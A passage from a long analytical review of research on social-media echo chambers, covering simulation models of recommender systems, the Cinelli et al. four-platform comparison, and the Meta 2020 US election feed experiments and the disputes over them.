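where cᵢⱼ is the number of friends they share, ε is a little noise that lets people with no friends in common meet, and η determines how strongly shared friends count. Take one candidate with six shared friends and another with three, and ignore the noise. At η = 0 they have equal chances, at η = 1 the first is twice as likely, and at η = 3 eight times. The user always accepts and drops one old friend at random, which keeps the number of friendships constant. Opinions play no part in either step.

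Then everybody updates their opinion at once:

xᵢ(t+1) = γxᵢ(t) + K × (average of tanh(αxⱼ(t)) over i's friends)

With γ = 0.99, an opinion fades by 1% per round if nobody reinforces it. K = 0.1 limits the influence of friends. The tanh function flattens out at a rate set by α = 0.3, so a friend with an extreme opinion has limited extra influence.

A user at +1 whose friends are all at +1 moves to 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.291 = 1.019. If half the friends are at −1 instead, the two halves cancel out and the user moves to 0.99. When every friend is at +1 or −1, the user's opinion strengthens only if more than about two thirds of them are at +1. Clustering therefore makes opinions more extreme, even though the rule doesn't include any dislike of opponents.

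With these settings, a connected network always ends in agreement if its friendships stay fixed or change at random, so any lasting split must come from how the recommender rewires the network. Santos and colleagues found that linking people who share many friends produces networks in which opinions can polarise, a result they call "inadvertent echo chambers". When they simulated a mix of users who move closer to opponents on contact and users who move away, linking people with few friends in common made opinions more moderate.

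Dantas Franco and colleagues added suggestions based on similar opinions, and ran 50 simulations for each combination of settings. When the recommender relied mainly on shared friends, the network split only if η was above 1, meaning that shared friends counted more than proportionally. It then broke into one tightly connected majority and many small communities on the other side. When the recommender relied mainly on similar opinions, the network split at about η = 1 into two camps of roughly equal size.

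When the recommender strongly favoured similar opinions, a weak preference for shared friends could also keep the camps connected and make opinions less extreme. This fits the table above, where friends of friends picked with little regard to rank are more mixed than a user's existing friends.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (January 2026) compared two ways of finding new contacts in a simpler model. The network tended to break into two parts when people could connect with anybody who shared their opinion. When they could only meet friends of friends, it broke into many smaller parts and polarisation was higher.

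### Suggested people compared with suggested posts

A platform can also help users find new accounts by putting strangers' posts in their feeds. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) compared the two approaches in *Segregation Before Polarization*, using 500 simulated users. Each user follows about 15 others, and opinions start evenly spread across the group between −1 and +1. In each round, a user sees recent posts from the accounts they follow, plus ten posts the platform recommends.

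Users consider only posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, and move a fraction α of the way towards the average of those posts. For example, a user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6 ignores the last one. The other two average 0.4, so with α = 0.05 the user moves to 0.21. With probability q, the user then unfollows an account whose post was too far away and follows the author of a recommended post that was close enough. Finally, users repost a post they agree with, with probability p, or otherwise write a new one.

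The link-based recommender picks recent posts from the accounts that share the most contacts with the user, while the content-based one picks posts whose opinions are closest to the user's. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,024 combinations of settings 36 times each, with α and q ranging from 0.005 to 1 and p from 0 to 0.5.

They measured segregation by how many of the accounts people follow hold opinions similar to their own, and polarisation by how far opinions across the whole population have split into groups. Either can come first. In two runs with random recommendations and q = 0.025, opinions polarised before the network segregated when α was 0.05, and the network segregated first when α was 0.005. If people change their minds slowly, they have time to replace the accounts they disagree with before opinions diverge.

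When α and q were similar, content-based recommendation tended to produce segregation first, while link-based recommendation more often produced polarisation first. When segregation came first, users became isolated from opposing views earlier and ended up in more tightly knit clusters, especially with content-based recommendation. In some runs where influence was much stronger than the tendency to switch accounts, content-based recommendation instead made polarisation happen earlier.

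When segregation came first, runs without reposting almost always ended in consensus, while a sizeable proportion of runs with reposting ended with opinions split into separate groups. Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) used a different simulation in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* and found that posting behaviour could either sustain polarisation or reverse it.

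The segregation index in these results measures agreement between users and the accounts they follow, so it reaches its maximum even when the whole population agrees. A high value early in a run can mean that two camps are separating or that everyone is converging, and only the polarisation measure distinguishes the two cases.

Users' own choices also play a large role in the model. Its users unfollow people they disagree with under every recommender, and the network still became segregated in a baseline run with random recommendations. In a separate check, link-based recommendation produced 60% more closed triangles of contacts than random recommendation, but the other overall measures hardly differed. Zhao and colleagues set the limit of 0.45 partly because opinions in such models tend to split into two camps at around 0.4. The simulations therefore compare recommenders in a population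 already prone to divide, and cannot be used to estimate how much of the division on a real platform comes from recommendations.

### Which assumptions match the data

The Twitter data support one part of these models, since suggestions created ties between people with contacts in common, but other parts fit less well. Users in Dantas Franco and colleagues' model accept every suggestion, while on Twitter acceptance varied greatly with an account's popularity. The networks in Zhao and colleagues' model do not develop the few enormous accounts that real platforms have, even though on Twitter those accounts gained the most from Who to Follow.

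*A general framework to link theory and empirics in opinion formation models* calls the tendency to befriend like-minded people well documented, but this tendency depends on the situation. In the experiment in *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, participants in a coordination task instead connected with people who disagreed with them, which kept the network from polarising.

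How contact changes opinions is less settled. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (Gezha and Kozitsin, 2026) reviews the evidence. Laboratory experiments typically show people moving closer together, while observational studies of online networks support the idea that people ignore distant views or move further from them. In earlier simulations the paper describes, whether personalisation polarised people depended largely on which of these rules was used. In another study it cites, link suggestions strengthened echo chambers only if the network was already divided enough, much as in the table of shared friends.

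In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) ran simulations on real network data from Twitter and found that some ways of recommending accounts increased polarisation and others reduced it. They still simulated changes in opinion with an averaging rule. Zhao and colleagues leave validation of their model to later work.

The most direct political check on Who to Follow is a 2024 audit by Kayla Duskin and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues summarise. Accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions ended up in denser but less politically uniform networks than accounts that grew through social endorsement. Denser networks are therefore not always more politically uniform, and a model that treats density as a sign of uniformity could overstate how far Twitter's suggestions divided its users.

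## Four platforms compared, 2021

Studies of Facebook or Twitter alone cannot show whether similar people would cluster less on a site with a different design. In February 2021 Cinelli and colleagues published a comparison of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, using more than 100 million pieces of content and more than a million users. They ran the same three tests on each platform. They found a split among users on Facebook and Twitter but not on Reddit or Gab, and concluded that platforms organised around social networks and news feed algorithms favour echo chambers.

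Users split by leaning in every Facebook and Twitter dataset the researchers examined. The cause is much less certain, because the four platforms differ in far more than their feeds, and the researchers had to measure leanings and contacts differently on each.

### Scoring users and linking them

Every test needs a leaning score for each user and a list of the user's contacts. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, Cinelli and colleagues scored each user by averaging the ratings of the news outlets the user linked to. The ratings covered 2,190 outlets and came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which places outlets on a scale from extreme left to extreme right.

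On Facebook, a user's score was the average label of the posts the user liked, and each post took the label of the page that published it. In the vaccine data, anti-vaccine pages were labelled +1 and pro-vaccine pages −1, so a user who liked nine anti-vaccine posts and one pro-vaccine post scored (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

| Platform | Topics, main one first | Period | Source of leaning score | Two users have a tie if |
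|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Abortion, gun control, Obamacare | June 2016 | Links to news outlets | One follows the other |
| Facebook | Vaccines, science and conspiracy theories, news | From 2010, for five to seven years | Likes on pages' posts | Both comment on the same post |
| Reddit | The subreddits r/politics, r/The_Donald and r/news | 2017 | Links to news outlets | One replies to the other |
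| Gab | The whole site | From November 2017, for a year | Links to news outlets | Both comment on the same post |

Twitter accounted for about 92 million of the 107 million items but fewer than 2% of the users. The 34 million tweets in the abortion data came from 7,401 people, an average of about 4,600 each, so these accounts were unusually active. Facebook accounted for more than a third of the users but only about 185,000 items, because the researchers counted the pages' posts but not users' likes and comments.

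The researchers could score the political leaning of at least 90% of users on Twitter and everyone in the Facebook data. On Reddit and Gab they could score only 13% to 20%, because most users there never linked to a rated outlet. The results for those two platforms therefore describe a minority who post news links and who may be more political than the rest.

### The neighbour test

Cinelli and colleagues separately measured two features of an echo chamber. Users' leanings must cluster at one or more points on the scale, and users must connect more with people of similar leanings.

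The neighbour test sets each user's own leaning against their neighbourhood average:

xᵢᴺ = (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if user i has a tie to user j and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ is the number of i's ties. A user at 0.8 whose contacts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and −0.5 has a neighbourhood average of 2.5/5 = 0.5. Without the one contact on the left, the average would be 0.75. A user whose five contacts all score 0.5 has the same average as the first user but no contacts on the left, so the average can hide such differences.

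The researchers then plotted each user's neighbourhood average against their own leaning. If politics doesn't affect who has ties with whom, people on the left and right have similar neighbourhood averages, and the points form a single flat band. If each side mostly has ties with its own members, the points form two separate patches.

### The community test

The community test uses an algorithm called Louvain to divide the network into groups based only on the ties between users. Each user starts as a group of one. The algorithm moves users into neighbouring groups whenever this raises modularity, the measure Conover and colleagues used to check the split in retweets. It then treats each group as a single user and repeats the process until no move raises modularity.

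Cinelli and colleagues discarded groups with one member and averaged the members' leanings in each remaining group. If people mainly have ties with their own side, some groups average well to the left and others well to the right, whereas every group's average is close to the whole population's if ties are unrelated to politics.

### The spreading test

For the spreading test, the researchers used an epidemic model to simulate a message passing through the network. A susceptible user has not heard the message, an infectious user knows it and passes it on, and a recovered user knows it but has stopped passing it on. One user starts as infectious. In each round, every infectious user passes the message to each susceptible contact with probability β, then stops with probability ν. The run ends when no infectious users remain.

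The recovered users at the end are everyone the message reached. Their average leaning is

μᵢ = (1/|Iᵢ|) Σⱼ xⱼ, summed over the users j in Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is the set of people reached from user i. If a message from a user at 0.8 reaches three others, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the average for the four is 0.7. The researchers averaged these values over all starting users with the same leaning. If μ rises with the leaning of the starting user, messages tend to stay on their own side. If μ is the same wherever a message starts, they don't.

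Cinelli and colleagues set ν to 0.2, so a user passes a message on for five rounds on average. They set β to 0.10 divided by the average number of contacts on Twitter, 0.05 divided by that number on Facebook and Gab, and 0.01 divided by it on Reddit. A Twitter user with an average number of contacts would pass a message to about 0.5 people in total, and an average Reddit user to about 0.05. Messages could travel far only through people with many more contacts than average. The researchers found similar results with other values of β, so the tenfold gap between Twitter and Reddit probably does not explain their different results.

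The spreading test adds less evidence than it may seem. Its simulated users pass on every message with the same probability, regardless of the message's politics or their own, and no feed selects what they read. All three tests use the same ties and scores, so an error in either would affect all three.

### Two camps or one

On Twitter and Facebook, a user's leaning correlated strongly with the average leaning of the user's contacts. The Louvain algorithm identified groups across the whole range of leanings, each made up of users with similar leanings. In simulations, messages mostly reached users who leaned the same way as the original sender.

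Reddit and Gab each had a single cluster of users, which leaned left in r/politics and right on Gab. All the groups within each platform had similar average leanings. The starting user's politics did not affect whom a message reached, but messages that started from users on the majority side reached larger audiences. The Gab data included almost no left-leaning users.

The main Facebook result concerns vaccines, not party politics. A score of −1 means that a user liked only pages in favour of vaccination, and the science and conspiracy data use a similar scale. Among the Facebook data, only the news data place users between left and right and so directly concern clustering by political leaning.

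The tests also measure something narrower than how many opponents a person meets. Suppose half the users on one platform score +0.8 and half score −0.8, and everyone has 90% of their ties with their own side. A right-leaning user's neighbourhood average is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. On another platform, 90% of users score +0.8, 10% score −0.8, and ties form at random. A right-leaning user there also has one opponent among every ten contacts, and the same neighbourhood average of 0.64.

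The plots would show two patches for the evenly divided platform and a flat band for the lopsided one. The tests would detect an echo chamber only on the evenly divided platform, although right-leaning users have the same proportion of ties with opponents on both. Only left-leaning users' ties differ, with 10% connecting them to the right on the divided platform and 90% on the lopsided one.

Cinelli and colleagues conceded that Reddit and Gab may each be a single echo chamber. They had been more definite in a draft posted the year before, *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2020), where they wrote that echo chambers dominated Facebook and Twitter but not Reddit and Gab.

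Their definition of polarisation also changed between the two versions. In 2020 they described a polarised population as one with two well-separated peaks of opinion, and in 2021 they added the case of a single, extreme peak. With the same data, a platform like Gab, where nearly all users are on one side, doesn't fit the 2020 description but could fit the 2021 one.

Lima, Reis and colleagues had already called Gab an echo chamber in *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018), which examined who had joined the site and what they shared. They found that Gab housed users whom other networks had banned, some possibly for hate speech, and that its readers rarely came across content from the other political side. This suggests that users cluster because of who joins each platform, an explanation that *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) examines.

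### The news on Facebook and Reddit

The contrast between platforms could come from the topics, since a debate about vaccines may divide people more sharply than a general political forum does. Cinelli and colleagues therefore compared Facebook and Reddit on the same subject, news. The data cover 180 Facebook pages run by news outlets and r/news, a large general forum on Reddit. The same organisation rated the outlets for both platforms.

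Facebook users still separated by political leaning, and messages mostly reached users with leanings similar to the sender's. On Reddit's r/news, by contrast, the distribution of leanings had one peak, and even users with more extreme leanings tended to interact with the majority.

This is the study's best evidence for a real difference between Facebook and Reddit, because users on both sites were reacting to ordinary news, which removes the objection about topics. On r/news, people of different leanings ended up in the same threads. But much else differed between the two samples. The Facebook data cover six years from 2010, while the Reddit data cover 2017. The Facebook sample also included only users who had liked at least three posts and commented at least three times, which favours regular readers.

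The study also compares 180 separate Facebook pages with a single Reddit forum, r/news. Everyone on r/news sees the same list of stories, whereas a Facebook user who follows a conservative outlet's page may never see a liberal outlet's comment section. This difference in structure could by itself make Facebook users appear more clustered.

On Facebook, scores and ties also came from activity on the same pages. Someone who reacts only to one outlet's posts gets that outlet's label as a score, and their contacts are the other people who comment there, most of whom probably like its posts too. This places the user in a like-minded cluster almost automatically. The result is evidence that left and right used different pages, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro's index measures whether they visit different news sites. It is weaker evidence about who interacts with whom, because two people may comment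 on the same post without reading each other's comments.

The small number of ties per user could also have made a division harder to see on Reddit. In the 2020 version, Cinelli and colleagues listed an average of 700 ties per user in the Facebook news network and three in the r/news network. Suppose both sites have two equal camps, and each tie has a 70% chance of being with someone from the user's own side. With 700 ties, practically every user's contacts would come mostly from their own side. With three ties, about 22% of users would have two or three contacts from the other side by chance, so the two clusters would overlap on the plot. A real but moderate division would therefore be much easier to see on Facebook.

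### Whether feeds explain the contrast

Follow networks and ranked feeds could plausibly favour echo chambers because users' choices and the feed's predictions influence each other. A forum like r/news instead shows everyone the same threads, in an order that depends on other people's votes. The pattern across the four platforms fits this explanation, but the data contain no direct evidence of a feed's effect. The researchers could not see which posts any feed showed to whom, and they did not compare users with and without ranking.

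The Twitter test used follow links from June 2016. Twitter had begun ranking its timeline only earlier that year, so users had formed nearly all of those links while the site showed posts in chronological order. The ranked feed can hardly have influenced the links, though suggestions from Who to Follow may have.

The Facebook data do not record who is friends with whom, and many of the people who commented on the same public post were presumably strangers. The study therefore cannot show that Facebook's friend network produced the clusters, although half of the proposed explanation is that the platform is "organised around social networks".

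Gab also provides little evidence about the effect of feeds. Its users did not split into left and right camps, but the data included almost no left-leaning users, so no feed could have divided them that way, whether or not Gab personalised its feed less than Twitter did. The study describes Gab's design as similar to Twitter's, yet the two platforms had very different patterns of clustering. If anything, this suggests that the mix of users matters a good deal.

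Each Reddit dataset came from a single subreddit, and the choice of subreddit determined which way most users leaned. In r/politics, most leaned left. In the 2020 version, users of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, ranged from the centre to the extreme right, and the average leaning of a user's neighbourhood was around +0.25 whatever the user's own position in that range.

On Facebook, by contrast, the researchers pooled pages from both camps. Their vaccine data combine 145 pages in favour of vaccination with 98 against. If they had analysed only the 98 anti-vaccine pages, Facebook would probably have shown a single cluster of users too. Reddit might well have shown two if they had combined r/politics with r/The_Donald. The clusters that appear therefore depend partly on whether a dataset covers one community or several opposing ones.

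This objection does not entirely invalidate the Reddit result. Neither r/politics nor r/news is partisan by name, and people of any leaning can join. Users outside the majority interacted mostly with the majority. A subreddit may well keep a political minority in contact with its opponents better than a set of Facebook pages does, as long as the minority stays.

Cinelli and colleagues also gave more than one account of which feature mattered. In their introduction they pointed to social networks and news feed algorithms, but in their conclusions they distinguished feeds that users can adjust, such as Reddit's, from feeds that they cannot, such as Facebook's and Twitter's. Both accounts separate Facebook and Twitter from Reddit, so the results cannot favour one over the other. Grouping the datasets by whether they contain one camp or two opposing camps would separate the platforms in the same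 way. With four platforms, almost any difference in design that groups Facebook with Twitter will match the pattern.

### How later surveys repeat the contrast

In a 2025 survey of research on social media, Di Marco and colleagues describe the difference between platforms with fewer caveats than the 2021 study did. They write that platforms with strong algorithmic curation, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, "consistently exhibit stronger ideological clustering" than platforms with little or no personalisation, such as Reddit and Gab. They suggest that the way platforms select content is the cause. Cinelli and Walter Quattrociocchi, who both worked on the 2021 study, co-wrote the survey.

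"Consistently" is too strong for what the sentence's three cited works support. The 2021 comparison did not cover YouTube or TikTok. Gaines and Mondak's study of ideological clustering in online social networks dates from 2009, before TikTok or Gab existed. The third work, a 2019 preprint by Munger and Phillips, is about YouTube politics. None of the three can support the claim about TikTok, and only the 2021 comparison covers Gab, where its authors acknowledged that they might be looking at one large echo chamber.

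Di Marco and colleagues are more cautious in the same survey's limitations section, where they write that the contribution of algorithms, moderation and interface design remains hard to separate from what users would do anyway. They recommend comparing platforms, or one platform before and after a policy change, with data collection planned jointly for that purpose. The topics and periods in the 2021 comparison do not match because it used datasets that other projects had already collected for other purposes.

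### What changes when the measure changes

Researchers disagree about echo chambers partly because they measure different things. Those who map ties between users tend to report echo chambers, while those who ask people about everything they read and watch may well not.

The type of link studied affects the result even within a single platform. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Retweets Amplify the Echo Chamber Effect*, built two networks from one sample of Twitter users, one linking users to the accounts they followed and the other to the accounts they retweeted. Both contained echo chambers, but they were more pronounced in the retweet network, and the accounts people retweeted shared more polarised content than the accounts they followed. Researchers often use retweets because follow links are hard to collect, and Rao and colleagues concluded that such studies overestimate both echo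 chambers and exposure to polarised content.

Their result makes the 2021 Twitter findings somewhat more reliable, because Cinelli and colleagues used follow links rather than retweets. But it also makes comparisons between platforms harder to trust. If two kinds of tie among the same people give different results, a gap between Twitter measured by follows and Reddit measured by replies could be due entirely to the type of tie.

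Studies of Reddit also conflict. De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit*, found that Trump and Clinton supporters interacted more with the opposing side than with their own. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, reported echo chambers inside a single subreddit, with nearly 40% of interactions between like-minded users. Whether 40% is high depends on the share expected by chance, which depends on how many camps the researchers distinguish and how large each one is. Random contact would give 50% with two equal camps and 33% with three.

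Replies are the tie most likely to make a divided population look mixed, because people reply to opponents to argue with them. Conover and colleagues' Twitter users looked divided by retweets but mixed by mentions, and their mention network resembles the 2021 study's Reddit network much more than its Twitter network. If Cinelli and colleagues had linked Twitter users by replies, as they did on Reddit, a good part of the contrast between the two platforms might have disappeared.

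## Facebook's feed experiments in the 2020 election, published from 2023

The 2021 comparison of four platforms had no data on what users' feeds showed them. Facebook kept such data, but outsiders could not use it or experiment with the feed. In August 2020 Facebook (2020) announced a partnership that would let outside academics do some of both during that year's US presidential election. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

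### Who controlled the research

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. Facebook covered the costs, including payments to participants, but the academics took no money from the company and did not need its approval to publish (Fortune, 2020). According to Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text. They also registered their hypotheses and analyses in a public archive before any data were available, so that nobody could later select outcomes or subgroups for their striking results.

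The academics never held individual users' records, but they checked code and could watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who observed the project for three years as its independent rapporteur, described the arrangement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds, and it turned down suggestions for new kinds of intervention that would have required changing how Facebook worked. It also refused one team's request for records of who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another paper in the project used a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

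Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those first. Those experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the recommendation is weak evidence of motive. Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against copying it.

Within these limits, the researchers could change which posts or advertisements people saw and have people leave the platform for a few weeks. None of these changes altered friend or group suggestions.

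### What 208 million users could see and did see

One of the four papers, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), was observational rather than experimental. It used aggregate data on 208 million American users to follow political news through similar stages to the 2015 study, which had covered 10 million. The data, as described in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), ran from 1 September 2020 to 1 February 2021 and included 640,000 articles with more than 100 shares each, from 35,000 websites. The researchers recorded who could have seen each article in their feed, who saw it, and who then clicked, liked, commented or reshared.

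Facebook's software had estimated every user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers counted users at 0.35 or below as liberal and those at 0.65 or above as conservative, then computed Gentzkow and Shapiro's segregation index. The index stayed around 0.35 for the websites whose articles people saw. That would happen if, for example, the average conservative saw news from sites whose audience was 65% conservative, and the average liberal saw news from sites whose audience was 30% conservative.

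Gentzkow, who also worked on the 2020 project, had estimated the same index at 0.075 for American online news in 2009. The two figures are far apart, but they are not directly comparable. The 2009 figure used people's self-reported politics and covered all visits to news and opinion sites. The Facebook figure covers only political news and compares people whom software classified as well away from the political center.

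González-Bailón and colleagues reported that ideological segregation rose at each stage, from the news people could have seen to the news they saw and then to the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. Most of the stories that Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated false were in that part.

News from Pages and groups had more politically segregated audiences than news from friends. The researchers inferred that politics influences people's choice of Pages and groups far more than their choice of friends. This is plausible, since few people cut off relatives over politics, but some people presumably joined groups or followed Pages because Facebook suggested them.

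Posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook in these months. The figures therefore describe a small part of the feed, though the part most relevant to politics.

### Counting by website or by article

In a letter to the journal, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023), one of the researchers behind the 2015 study, disputed the finding that ranking increased segregation. Messing pointed out that the increase appears when articles are grouped by website. When each article is counted separately, segregation is higher throughout, but it does not differ meaningfully between what people could see and what they did see.

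An invented example shows how both results can come from the same data. Four items each start with 100 views, and 90% of each item's audience is from one side. Two are videos, one popular on the left and one on the right, on a site like YouTube that hosts content of all political leanings. The third item is on a left-wing site and the fourth is on a right-wing site.

When views are counted by article, 90% of conservatives' views are on articles with a 90% conservative audience and 10% are on articles with a 10% conservative audience. Their average exposure to fellow conservatives is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Liberals' average exposure to conservatives is 0.18, so the index is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. When views are counted by website, the mixed site seems to bring the two sides together because its audience is half conservative, although hardly anyone there views the same articles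 as the other side. Half of everyone's views are on that site, so conservatives' average exposure drops to 0.66, liberals' rises to 0.34, and the index falls to 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32.

Suppose the feed ranks links to the mixed site lower, for reasons unrelated to politics, and its two videos get 50 views each while the other two articles get 150.

| Stage | Views of each video on the mixed site | Views of each article on the partisan sites | Index by website | Index by article |
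|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could see | 100 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Did see | 50 | 150 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Ranking can appear to raise segregation by half when it is measured by website, even if segregation measured by article does not change because every article already had a one-sided audience. Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* suggests that something like this happened on Facebook. Links to sites with politically mixed audiences, such as YouTube, Twitter or Reddit, may rank lower because Facebook's own videos load faster, for example, or because its software catches more spam and misinformation on those sites. These explanations are guesses, since outsiders cannot see the ranking model.

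There is a strong case for measuring segregation by article rather than by website. González-Bailón and colleagues themselves wrote that focusing on websites probably understates segregation, perhaps substantially. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* (2025) describes a similar result for the Wall Street Journal, which looks centrist when averaged over all its readers on social media. When Green and colleagues analyzed it by article, they found that only a tiny percentage of its stories were centrist, while some circulated only on the right and others only on the left.

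Both of these studies, like the one from 2015, measure an article's slant by its audience, so the same agency report can score differently on a left-wing site and a right-wing site. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured slant from the content instead. They trained a language model on about 3,000 articles that experts had rated from very left-wing to very right-wing, then used it to rate about a million articles from some 100 American outlets in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet.

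On Facebook, the gap in slant between the articles that Republicans and Democrats clicked on was 53% larger when Braghieri and colleagues rated each article than when they gave every article its outlet's average slant. Republicans and Democrats who went straight to an outlet's homepage read articles of nearly the same slant within that outlet, but those who arrived through social media did not. This suggests that something in the stream of shared articles sorts people within outlets as well as between them.

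Most of this gap, 83%, was already present in the articles that appeared in people's feeds, before anybody clicked. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that if feeds had contained only what each user's friends shared, the gap in exposure would have been at least 60% of its actual size. Friends' sharing therefore explains most of the exposure gap, and Pages, groups and ranking together could have added at most 40%. The estimate does not separate the effects of those three.

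### What the dispute leaves standing

Messing's objection weakens the claim that ranking increased segregation in 2020, but the overall figure combines changes in opposite directions. After ranking, segregation was slightly higher for articles that friends and Pages posted, even when counted article by article. It was lower for articles in groups, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the increases for friends and Pages were both statistically and practically significant, and that the decrease for groups was very large. They did not know why groups changed in the opposite direction, but they took the pattern as confirmation that Facebook's ranking choices shape what people see. They also noted that segregation by article rose for most of the period among users with a high interest in politics. Finally, they pointed out that the articles' audiences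 became more one-sided after ranking, by either way of counting, with a growing cluster on the right.

That last result can coexist with a flat index, because the index averages over people's views while the other measure describes how the articles' audiences spread out between left and right. But Messing has the stronger argument about how much of the clustering on Facebook came from ranking. Ranking made little difference to the overall index by article, whereas the news available to users was already heavily segregated before ranking began. Facebook's suggestions had helped determine what was available, as González-Bailón and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement.

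The publicity overstated the evidence in both directions. The cover of the *Science* issue that carried the papers suggested that Facebook's algorithms were "Wired to Split" the public. Messing thought the four papers did not settle that, and was just as critical of Meta for presenting them as clearing it of blame.

### Switching the ranking off

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of feed ranking by randomly giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while the rest kept the ordinary ranked feed. They recruited participants in August through invitations at the top of the feed and surveyed them before and after the election. About 23,000 Facebook users took part.

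People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *Science* published no day-by-day explanation for this, but *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that the decline can build on itself over three months, because users who log in less often also post less, receive fewer likes and comments, and so have less reason to log in. Iyer also notes that some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

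The chronological feed also increased the share of content from sources that Facebook considered untrustworthy by over two thirds, and cut uncivil content by almost half. A companion experiment removed all reshared posts, which are often how political news spreads on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues ran a third, in which the feed ranked posts from like-minded sources lower. The average for people with the ordinary feed is the same in all three, so their results are easy to compare. The last column is calculated from the other two.

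| Feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from cross-cutting sources | Like-minded share of posts from sources with a clear leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | 72% |
| Chronological feed | 48.1% | 18.7% | 72% |
| Ranked, without reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 72% |
| Ranked, like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 56% |

Switching off ranking reduced posts from the user's own side and from the other side in the same proportion. Posts from friends, Pages and groups without a clear leaning replaced them. Among sources with a clear leaning, 72% were on the user's side with or without ranking. This is good evidence that the like-minded majority in people's feeds in 2020 came mainly from the friends, Pages and groups they were connected to, and that ranking added little.

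The table counts all posts, including non-political ones, and sorts them by the politics of whoever posted them. For political posts alone, the ranked feed seems to have been less one-sided. Messing found in the supplementary material that the ranked feed showed people fewer political posts from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Ranking and suggestions from earlier years also still affected both feeds.

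Guess and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarisation and disagreement on issues, but they found no significant difference in either, or in political knowledge or turnout. People whose feeds had no reshared posts knew less about the news, by one of the two estimates that Iyer reports, and were no less polarised.

### Cutting like-minded posts by a third

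The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed exposure the most. They first reported that in the summer of 2020, the median Facebook user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed and news 6.7%.

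The researchers then randomly assigned 23,377 consenting users to an ordinary feed or to one that demoted everything from like-minded sources, political or not. They reasoned that friends' baby pictures and recipes also reveal who those friends are, and that demoting only political posts would have barely changed some people's feeds. A trial run had shown how strong the demotion could be without leaving some feeds almost empty.

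Like-minded posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. On a typical day, participants saw 92 of them out of 255 posts, compared with 143 out of 267 with the ordinary feed. Posts from sources without a clear leaning rose by ten percentage points, and cross-cutting posts rose by seven. The feed can only promote what a user's contacts produce, so people whose friends mostly vote like them have few opposing posts available.

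Users partly compensated for the demotion by being more likely to like, click or comment on the like-minded posts they saw, though their total interactions with such posts fell because they saw fewer. They were less likely to interact with the cross-cutting posts they saw. The demotion also lowered the share of uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81%, and the share of posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation from 0.76% to 0.55%.

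Nyhan and colleagues had registered eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views, opinions of the candidates and belief in claims of election fraud. None changed significantly. Seven of the estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on how consistently people's voting and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056, with a wider margin of error. The researchers also found no effects in 272 registered subgroup comparisons, which included people with more extreme views or less political knowledge.

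### The emergency changes

Meta was also changing the ordinary feed during the experiments. In the weeks around the election, it introduced 63 temporary measures, known internally as "break-glass" measures, many of them to slow false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that the measures affect the comparison between the chronological and ranked feeds, because the ranked feed was in an unusual state.

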